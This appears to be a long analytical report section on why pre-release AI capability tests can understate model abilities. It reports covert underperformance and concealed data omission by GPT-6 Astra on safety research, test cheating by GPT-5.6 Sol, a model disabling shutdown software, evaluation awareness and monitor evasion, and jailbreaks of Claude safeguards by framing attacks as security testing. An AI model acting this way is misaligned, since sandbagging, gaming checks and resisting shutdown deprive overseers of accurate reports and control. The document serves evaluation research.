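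OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six. The exception was a request for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry but did not share them.

The missing criteria matter because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and still received a rating below High. It fell short on the fourth, ProtocolQA, which covers errors in published procedures, so the rating seemed to depend heavily on that test. A year later, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra High, although Astra also fell short on ProtocolQA. OpenAI weighs other evidence and had changed some of the tests, but outsiders cannot tell which result would have changed either rating.

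METR reviewed the study under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 working days. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request, without changing its own conclusions. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

### How often developers train for the test

Few developers appear to test versions of their models trained for specific dangerous tasks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025) that companies were underestimating risks by not testing such versions. He wrote that only OpenAI had committed to these tests, and that its public reports did not make clear whether it had run them. One reader, whose team helped start dangerous-capability testing in 2022, recalled that everyone then expected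 fine-tuning to become part of the tests. Almost three years later, it was still not the norm.

Another reader objected that the most capable version of a model does not exist yet at release, since users later build new scaffolds and fine-tuned versions. Adler largely agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions internally and do not seem to test those either. Leading companies also rarely test a model both with and without its safeguards, according to *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025).

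The gpt-oss study is the kind of test Adler wanted, but it covered a model whose weights OpenAI was about to publish, the case in which the company had said it would consider fine-tuning. There is a reasonable argument for treating closed models differently, since their users cannot train them freely and a developer that trains a dangerous version has to protect it from theft.

A developer that has never fine-tuned a closed model for a dangerous task knows less about what a thief would gain by stealing it. It also gives up the most dependable method of uncovering hidden abilities in the password experiments. Those experiments suggest that a basic version of the test could take little effort, since a few good demonstrations often recovered most of the missing ability. The test would work best where experts can write good answers, and worst for abilities beyond those of the people writing them.

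## Limits of the test, refusals and deliberate underperformance

A test can understate a model's ability even when the tester chooses good prompts, tools and budgets and fine-tunes the model. The tasks may be too easy to show the model's limit, or the scoring rule may ignore part of what the model achieved. The model may also refuse tasks or deliberately underperform without saying so.

### METR's time horizon

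METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages their successful times. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long the task takes people, and the time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%.

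The curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the probability of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and b sets how sharply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it works on them. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The horizon also hides a lot of variation between tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest.

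The horizon also depends on the kind of task. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and security. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by sight.

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model solves and some that it fails. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Even so, Claude Opus 4.6 soon solved some of the hardest tasks. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's confidence interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy."

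METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, because just five of its 228 tasks were that long. When METR added the model to its chart in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The formula shows why so few long tasks are a problem. If b is 1, three models with very different horizons would get these results:

| True time horizon | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 8-hour tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks | Expected successes on five 16-hour tasks |
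|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 94% | 67% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 32 hours | 97% | 80% | 67% | 3.3 |
| 64 hours | 98% | 89% | 80% | 4.0 |

The third model can handle tasks four times as long as the first, but would solve only one or two more of the five longest, so one broken task or a lucky run could hide the difference. METR's 16-hour figure for Mythos Preview is therefore a sound lower bound, but treating it as the model's limit may understate its ability by a large factor. Longer tasks would help, but METR has to pay people to spend days on them.

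Other tests are no longer hard enough either. OpenAI thinks this may be true of two of the four biology tests behind Astra's High rating, and is considering retiring them. It has already retired the two hacking tests it used for its High threshold. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

A test can reach its ceiling well below full marks. Astra scored 58.3 out of 100 on the medical conversations in HealthBench, and OpenAI believes leading models are already approaching a "noise ceiling" there. Above such a ceiling, score differences reflect flaws in the questions and grading more than differences between models.

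### How METR counted cheating

METR found a different problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026: the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. METR (2026) defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests for the final answer. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

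METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | — |

If Sol cheated on a task it could have solved honestly, counting the run as a failure understates its ability. Counting it as a success credits Sol with software skills when it may have shown only that it could break the test. Excluding runs with cheating removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the upper end of the interval exceeds five years of full-time work.

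METR considers none of the three numbers robust, and the two higher ones are far above 16 hours, the point at which its tasks stop being reliable. METR also believes that the amount of cheating depends partly on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the instructions.

METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, which both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That inference is reasonable, but the safety conclusion rested mostly on evidence from outside METR's own test.

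The treatment of cheating changed Sol's result more than twentyfold, but some other choices in the calculation matter much less. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that capping task lengths at eight hours would lower the 50% horizon by 10% to 15%.

Scoring rules can also reverse the ranking of two models. GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 on HealthBench and Astra 56.9, but GPT-5.5's answers were about a third longer, and longer answers have more chances to earn points. OpenAI therefore subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters over 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. After that adjustment, Astra leads 58.3 to 56.5. The adjustment makes sense if users prefer concise answers, but a developer measuring how much medical knowledge a model can produce might prefer the original scores.

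### Refusals

Refusals normally earn no credit, so better safety training can make a model look less capable. OpenAI reports that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of its biology tests. On the 60 questions about tacit knowledge, Astra answered 38 correctly (63%). Counting refusals as successes raises its score to 54 (90%), which implies that it refused about 16 questions.

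SecureBio's method of leaving out refused questions would give 38 out of 44, or about 86%. The three methods differ in whether they assume Astra would have got none of the 16 missing answers right, all of them, or the same proportion as the rest. Only the first assumption puts its score below OpenAI's 80% threshold. The questions a model refuses are probably not typical of the test, so none of the three methods is clearly correct.

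Testers can avoid the guesswork by using a version of the model that has little or no training to refuse, which OpenAI calls "helpful-only" and METR calls "railfree". OpenAI gave METR such a version of Sol and gave SecureBio one of Astra for biology testing. For SecureBio's capability tests, it also switched off its production safeguard classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. The UK's AISI recorded refusals separately when it tested whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research, and found no sabotage and very few refusals.

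OpenAI used a helpful-only version of Astra to test for Critical ability in biology. On a test of how mutations change a human protein, this version scored 0.35 and the ordinary model 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. On a test of how well coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary model 0.42, against a threshold of 0.75. The helpful-only version was slightly better at predicting how a virus that infects bacteria would evolve, but still fell far below the threshold. Refusals therefore do not seem to explain Astra's low scores on these tests. The comparison is imperfect because the helpful-only version is trained separately and may be better or worse for other reasons.

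All these methods depend on the tester knowing that the model has refused, so they do not work if the model appears to attempt the task but does it badly on purpose.

### Astra's lower scores on safety research

On November 4, 2026, OpenAI published a report on what it called "covert underperformance" in GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes the report at length. OpenAI researchers had noticed that on safety and alignment tasks, Astra added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. One project to evaluate sabotage by AI models had stalled for days with Astra, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

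To test the pattern, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks in which both tasks used the same underlying code, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The researchers changed only the names of variables and functions, the comments and the documentation, so that one task looked like AI safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. They scored Astra's work against a checklist it could not see.

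Astra completed about 10% of the items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. The technical content was the same under both framings, so a lack of skill cannot explain Astra's gap. A tester who had used only the safety version would have measured a score about 40% lower than Astra's score on the capabilities version.

OpenAI then removed some of the runs to see what was driving the gap:

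| Runs included | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs where Astra's reasoning stated a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs where its reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Most of the gap therefore came from runs in which Astra neither refused nor wrote down a decision to hold back. The last row links the gap to ethical doubt, but doubt may not have caused it. The runs with doubts may also have involved the tasks that looked most dangerous, in which case removing those runs would also remove the tasks that were hardest for Astra to accept.

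OpenAI also looked at its employees' everyday use of Astra for coding. In 0.25% of safety and alignment requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user. In one case, a researcher asked it to export data that included a grading model's reasoning. Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to mention the omission. OpenAI says the 0.25% figure may be a lower bound, since the experiment found that Astra often did less without writing down a decision to do so.

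This behaviour fits the definition of sandbagging at least in the cases where Astra decided to do less and concealed it. The reason is less clear. Marcus Williams of OpenAI wrote that there was no evidence of a strategy, and that a simpler explanation was that Astra found the tasks "sketchy" but did not want to refuse openly. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, also thought safety research might resemble requests that models learn to refuse. Such research often involves breaking a model's safeguards or training it to evade monitoring.

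Two results support this explanation. The gap grew by 50% when OpenAI added an instruction to be careful, and it had earlier grown from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. In one test, a program that had scored Astra's answers during that training scored covert underperformance higher than either an open refusal or a complete answer, but OpenAI has not established that this program caused the behaviour. Removing the effect of one set of training examples from the finished model closed the gap, but other experiments did not show that those examples were the sole cause.

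OpenAI searched a large number of Astra's reasoning records and found no sign that it was trying to hide its abilities, influence decisions about its release or strategically obstruct safety research. It could not rule out motives that Astra had not written down. This limit matters more for Astra than for earlier models because Astra can better control what it writes in its reasoning. In a separate test of how well models follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could evade monitors designed to detect this.

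Astra can hide underperformance when told to, but that is not evidence that it does so by choice. The paired tasks did not measure dangerous abilities, so they do not show that Astra's scores in biology or hacking were too low. Astra may, however, also treat the biology and hacking tests as "sketchy" and underperform on them. OpenAI's helpful-only results in biology offer some reassurance, but only if the helpful-only version did not receive the training that produced the caution.

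Critics objected more to the concealment than to the motive. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, argued that an aligned model would tell the user that it did not want to help. This matters for testing too, because testers can count open refusals and correct for them. In the password experiments, researchers knew how much ability they had hidden, but nobody knows whether even the 16% was the best Astra could do.

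### Awareness of being tested

A model might also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and usually measure it by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks that the situation looks like a test. This method misses any awareness that the model does not put into words.

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had it continue 54,218 real coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them and Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original records. Apollo Research found much higher rates in six artificial scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception or sabotage. At the second-highest reasoning effort, Astra showed awareness in 41.1% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 27.7%. At the highest, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

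Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way, because the model showed so much awareness of being tested and the testing lasted only three days. AISI's testers saw Astra attack outside targets in their simulated hacking exercises, but it often reasoned that the environment might be fake, so they could not tell whether it would attack real systems.

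OpenAI reported in its November 2026 system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, a Chinese model then the most used on one large platform for developers. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, the model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests when warned that shutdown was imminent, and in 2% when explicitly told to allow it. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated, so it might behave differently in normal use.

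Nearly all this evidence concerns propensity. A test of a model's behaviour can be badly misleading if the model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested, but a test of whether it can write an exploit is affected only if that awareness changes how hard it tries. On some of the hardest hacking problems, Astra's reasoning about the test was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, and a model that concludes it is might give up early. A model might equally try harder if it expects to be graded.

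OpenAI and Apollo reported in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that several leading models sometimes behaved in controlled tests as if they were hiding their aims. This makes it reasonable to check whether a model is deliberately concealing a dangerous ability, but it does not show that concealment caused any low score in a system card. thezvi noticed that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than its predecessor on some biology tests and worried about sandbagging. Ordinary variation, a change in training or more frequent refusals could produce the same small drop. Testers could help separate these explanations with a paired experiment like the one OpenAI used for safety research, giving the model the same biology problems with and without the signs of a safety test.

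## Abilities found by users and attackers

OpenAI could design its paired tasks because its researchers already suspected that Astra was holding back on safety research. Users can find an ability without suspecting it first, because they try a new model on whatever interests them, and sometimes it does something that no test covered.

Users find abilities that testers miss partly because there are far more users. If one conversation in a million would reveal an ability, a team that runs 10,000 trials has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but ten million users with one conversation each would see it about ten times. Users also have knowledge and material that testers lack. A keen player of geography games can judge a model's guess about where a photograph was taken, and a writer has drafts that nobody else has read.

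When many people try a model, some successes will be flukes, and people share a striking success more readily than a failure. A controlled test is therefore needed to show whether an ability exists and how strong it is.

### Chess in GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct

Slatton (2023) tried to build a chess program on GPT-4, hoping for a rating of about 1000 Elo. On the Elo scale, a player rated 400 points higher scores about ten points for every one the opponent scores. Even with detailed instructions, a description of the board and written reasoning, GPT-4 lost badly to a chess engine that looked one move ahead. Slatton reported that GPT could not play chess.

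Slatton reversed that verdict on September 18, the day OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a model that continues a piece of text instead of replying to messages as a chat model does. He estimated that it played at about 1800 Elo. It beat the chess engine Stockfish at a setting he estimated at 1700, lost respectably at 2000 and never attempted an illegal move. Carlini (2023) wrote in *Playing chess with large language models* that, until that week, machine-learning models had been good at chess only if someone designed them to play games.

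Later tests support the finding. *Debunking the Chessboard* describes hundreds of games against engines of various strengths and estimates the model's Elo rating at about 1750. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports a comparison of many language models in which the same model was the only one that played well.

It is less clear that GPT-4 had the same chess ability but did not show it. Slatton blamed his failure on the training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. Willison (2024) cites an OpenAI paper reporting that GPT-4's training data included records of chess games, all by players rated 1800 or higher. He also describes experiments in which three examples of valid moves greatly improved play. Still, Slatton's failure and success came from different models, so the difference between them is not an elicitation gap.

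Even people looking for hidden abilities can underestimate them. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* originally argued that ChatGPT could play at around 1000 Elo with the right prompt. According to a correction now at the top of the paper, this was an underestimate, and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct reaches 1800 to 2000 Elo.

### Locating photographs with o3

In April 2025, ChatGPT users began asking o3, OpenAI's new reasoning model, where photographs had been taken. TechCrunch's *The latest viral ChatGPT trend is doing reverse location search from photos* (2025) noted that OpenAI's safety report for o3 and the smaller o4-mini did not address this use. According to heise's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely*, OpenAI's announcement described the models' new skill at analysing images but did not explicitly mention location.

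OpenAI then sent TechCrunch a statement, which PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* (2025) quotes. In it, OpenAI listed "identifying locations in emergency response" among the benefits and said it had trained the models to refuse requests for private information. The company evidently knew that its models could, to some degree, work out where a photo was taken, but its safety report included no measure of how well they did so.

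The best-known example is a beach photo from the journalist Kelsey Piper, which o3 correctly placed in Monterey, California. Sceptics suggested that o3 had read location data stored in the file or remembered her earlier conversations. Scott Alexander checked this in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He used old personal photos that were not online and one picture from Google Street View. He copied screenshots of the images into new files to remove the stored data, and flipped them so that o3 could not easily match them to Street View.

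o3 placed a picture of rocks and an invented flag within a few kilometres of the right spot in Nepal. It placed a featureless plain in the correct region on the Texas–New Mexico border, though its guess was about 110 miles off. But it guessed Ohio for a dorm room in California and Minnesota for Alexander's old house in Michigan. Readers tried their own photos, and Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr* concludes that o3 did best on places that tourists photograph often.

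*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 13 models and 268 people without special training could tell where 500 photos were taken. The photos were mainly from California, and many were taken around private homes. The last column counts guesses within 564 metres of the true location, the distance at which Californian law treats a location as precise.

| | Photos answered | Median error on those answered | Share located within 564 m |
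|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |
| o3 | 80.8% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |

The median errors make the models look more accurate than they were, because the models could skip photos. GPT-4o seems so accurate only because it answered so few. The last column counts unanswered photos as misses, and on that measure o3 still succeeded more than twice as often as the people. Its lead was smaller against an expert. Willison's *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* reports that o3 narrowly won a five-round contest with a highly rated player of the photo-location game GeoGuessr.

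Luo and colleagues also show that some of this ability was present before o3. When they told GPT-4o to reason about the visual clues first, it answered 74% of the photos it had previously left unanswered and located about 12% of them within 564 metres.

Piper had written a very long prompt for o3, adding advice each time the model made a mistake, and many people credited the prompt with the results. More than a year later, Goedecke, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, tested it on 200 photos from public collections. The median error was 102 km with Piper's prompt and 83 km with a simple one. The model may have seen some of the photos in training, but that would apply to both prompts. It had been good at the task all along, without the long prompt.

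It is unclear whether newer models kept the ability to geolocate photos. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had median errors of about 160 km on Goedecke's photos, nearly twice o3's. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, from a group of investigative journalists, used 20 unpublished holiday photos and found GPT-5 considerably worse than o4-mini at its high reasoning setting. Luo and colleagues found GPT-5 better than both o3 and o4-mini. They used many more photos, but mostly from one state, while Bellingcat's came from every continent. If the ability did decline, a developer can't assume testing its newest model will show everything its older ones can do.

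### Naming the author of unpublished text

Piper also privately tested new models by pasting in her unpublished drafts and asking who had written them. She writes in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named her in April 2026 from 125 words about a Ukrainian television series, while ChatGPT and Gemini guessed other writers. Opus 4.7 also recognised her in a school progress report, a film review, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier.

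She used a private mode with no stored information about her, and got the same result for the first draft on a friend's computer and through the API, the connection programmers use. The model failed to identify friends who publish little under their own names, though it sometimes guessed other people in the same circle.

One reader suggested a less impressive explanation, which was that the model might have learned to answer with Piper's name when asked to identify a writer, because she had often played this guessing game in public. That would fit her finding that it wrongly named her as the author of a friend's messages, but it does not explain why the game also worked for other people. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished novel. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you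 are*, got the same result, although he calls himself one of the most minor internet personalities.

Other people's attempts failed or needed a hint. In *Claude knows who you are*, a discussion of Stevens's experiment, one commenter said Claude found the right name only after being told that the writer was British. *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7* reports that the model, asked about the same short Finnish text 30 times, named the wrong person 23 times. A user who asked once would probably have got a confident wrong answer, and taking the most common answer from many attempts would not have helped.

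*Claude doesn't know who you are* reports that the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, refused far more often than Opus 4.7 and never identified the writer, whom Opus 4.7 had often recognised. One reader had to persuade Opus 4.8 over four rounds before it would guess, and its first 20 names did not include his. Some readers thought that Anthropic had trained the model to decline while the ability remained, and others thought that the model had become worse at many things.

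In November 2026, *Frontier models need only one text* tested newer models under controlled conditions. Its private texts were by writers whose names had never been public, and its public texts appeared after Claude Opus 5.5 was released, so that model could not have learned the answers in training. Claude Fable 5.2 named the most writers in every category. Opus 5.5 correctly named an author of 43% of recent papers on language processing. A paper's topic and citations probably help, so the figure does not measure style recognition alone.

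Three of the models did better on the private texts than on public Reddit comments and stories, which is strong evidence that they were not recalling memorised answers. The study confirms the ability in models released months after Opus 4.7, but it cannot show how reliable Opus 4.7 was in April.

Anthropic may have seen an early sign. One commenter on Stevens's experiment recalled that the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 described the model recognising a native Russian speaker from six bland English words. If the commenter is right, the card included an anecdote about a related skill, and users later worked out what it could mean for anonymity.

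### Erdős problems and unpublished failures

Thomas Bloom started his list of Erdős problems in 2023 for his own use, according to Quanta Magazine. By late 2025, it had become an informal test of AI models because anyone could paste an open problem into a chat. Dataconomy reported in January 2026 that 15 problems had moved from open to solved since December, and that AI models were credited in 11 of the solutions. Many of the attempts used OpenAI's GPT-5.2. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao called one of the model's proofs "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem.

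The same article describes a database of AI attempts on these problems, including the failures. Between 1% and 2% of attempts succeeded, mostly on the easier problems. At that rate, users who tried 1,000 problems once each would solve 10 to 20 of them. The news would cover those solutions but few of the 980 or so failures.

Tao gives further reasons for caution in The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. Erdős problems differ enormously in difficulty, and many of the easier ones had never received serious attention, so a problem may have stayed open for 50 years because nobody tried it. In several cases, a model "solved" a problem and someone then found a published solution.

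Bloom roughly estimated that AI had solved three to five of the harder problems by August 2026, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5.5, a newer model than GPT-5.2, solved none on Epoch's official test of such problems. Users showed that released models could sometimes produce new mathematics. But the successes came from a very large number of attempts by people who could check the proofs, so the number of successes is weak evidence of how often a model succeeds.

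### Attackers as testers

People who misuse a model also show what it can do, and they have stronger reasons to persist than most users. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that GTG-1002, a group it linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude Code for much of the work in an espionage campaign. The attackers got past Claude's refusals by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic also said Claude sometimes overstated its findings and reported login details that did not work.

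Security researchers criticized Anthropic for not publishing technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could use to check its account. Some also doubted that the model had worked as independently as Anthropic claimed.

The campaign is hard to compare with the hacking scores in a system card, which come mainly from practice exercises that the model does alone, whereas GTG-1002's operators chose real targets and supplied the surrounding tools. Anthropic's safety policy also set no formal capability threshold for hacking at the time, so the campaign did not show that a rating was wrong. If Anthropic's account is right, the campaign is evidence that practice scores are a poor guide to what a model can do alongside skilled people.

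Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Both models were later taken off the market because of a report by Amazon researchers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

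On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on July 1, after a suspension of 19 days by McCann's count (*Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, 2026).

The Amazon researchers had found a weakness in the safeguards, not an ability that Anthropic's tests had missed. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 because it already knew how capable the shared model was at hacking. It also says that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in making that claim, because the government had restricted its product. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.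 Anthropic does not say whether CAISI repeated the comparison with weaker models.

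## Biology: question sets, expert comparisons and laboratory trials

Pre-release biology tests use stand-in tasks and comparisons with humans, and the same model can look harmless or alarming depending on which ones the testers choose.

### Planning on paper

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Participants had five hours to write answers to five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Outside specialists marked the answers without knowing who had used the model.

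With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of 10 among the experts and 0.25 among the students. Neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", where uplift means how much access to the model improves people's performance.

The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. OpenAI acknowledged that with about 25 people in each comparison group, only a very large difference would have reached statistical significance. GPT-4 also lacked web browsing and data analysis tools, and OpenAI thought these might have made it noticeably more useful. Only the experts had a version that never refused, so refusals may have held back the students.

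RAND, a US research institute, had run a similar trial in which small groups planned attacks. It concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought both conclusions might overstate the results and pointed out that RAND had tested only the ability to produce a plan.

OpenAI used a similar design to test its next main model, GPT-4o. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), some participants had only the internet, some had GPT-4o, and some had a helpful-only version of it. The company rated GPT-4o, and later o3, below High in biology.

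*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, an outside review co-written by Sara Hooker of Cohere Labs, also found that the available literature suggested no immediate risk from current models, although it described the studies as early and often speculative. By January 2025, however, the *International AI Safety Report* warned that rapid gains on biology tests were making it harder to rule out large-scale risks from models in the near future. It added that developers and governments keep much of the key evidence confidential.

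### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio tested the ability to work out why an experiment has failed, a skill closer to laboratory work. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions in its Virology Capabilities Test, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leave out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent language model, describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image. Human experts answered 21.1% of the other 107 correctly.

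o3 did better than 94% of the virology experts, even though they answered questions in their own specialties, according to a post by METR (2026). This does not contradict OpenAI's rating, because the High threshold concerns whether a model can meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and a high score on expert questions doesn't establish that. It did weaken one argument for safety, since developers had until then been able to point out that their models performed worse than experts.

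Human scores on virology questions vary a lot. In July 2025, OpenAI put the average human score at 40% on a set of 350 questions from SecureBio. For GPT-6 Astra in 2026, it used 322 questions and a threshold of 31%. A model that scored 35% would fall below the human average on the 2025 set but above the threshold on the 2026 set. The sets are not identical, so the figures don't show that experts became worse. But a headline that a model "beats virologists" means little without details of the questions and the comparison group.

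### Precautionary ratings

Anthropic was the first of the two companies to act on this uncertainty. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard of its safety policy. This meant adding classifiers that block help with weapons work and strengthening its security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed the standard.

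Anthropic's policy requires the stronger safeguards unless the company has established that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports that Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed them. The company kept the option of relaxing the safeguards if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold. If users had found more biological ability than the tests had, the safeguards would already have been in place.

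OpenAI took the same step two months later with ChatGPT agent, which combined web research with control of a browser. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and the company judged that several small improvements could together bring a model to that level.

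The scores did not settle the matter, because the verdict depended on which human comparison OpenAI used:

| Question set | Human comparison | Human score | Models tested by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Average | 40% | All scored higher, including GPT-4o |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th-percentile PhD expert | 63% | All scored higher |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Experts' consensus | 80% | None scored higher |
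| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Median PhD expert | 42% | All scored lower |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | Experts' consensus | 54% | All scored lower |

GPT-4o would have qualified as High if a model only had to beat the average person on the virology questions, but ChatGPT agent would not have qualified if it had to beat the experts' consensus on every question set. None of these comparisons measures how much a model would help a novice, so OpenAI had to decide what the scores implied.

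ChatGPT agent did not outscore earlier models on the virology questions. On ProtocolQA, OpenAI first reported that a version of o3 that did not refuse requests and could browse the web scored 43%, slightly above the median expert. After OpenAI did more to remove leaked answers, o3's score fell below the median, so the first published figure had overstated the model's ability.

In SecureBio's outside check of ChatGPT agent, staff entered selected questions by hand through the ordinary chat interface. Partway through, an apparent product fault made the agent stop carrying out long chains of searches and calculations and answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning. It scored below o3 on the two question sets affected, one on human pathogens and one on molecular biology. These scores probably understate what it could do when it worked as intended.

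The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favoured the newer agent, but one would also expect a system built for web research to do better on such questions.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5's main reasoning version as High capability in biology and chemistry, again as a precaution and without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It did not take this precaution for the model's hacking ability.

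### RAND's reassessment

In 2025, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which reached nearly the opposite conclusion from RAND's earlier trial. Brent and McKelvey argued that developers' assessments gave a false sense of security. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024.

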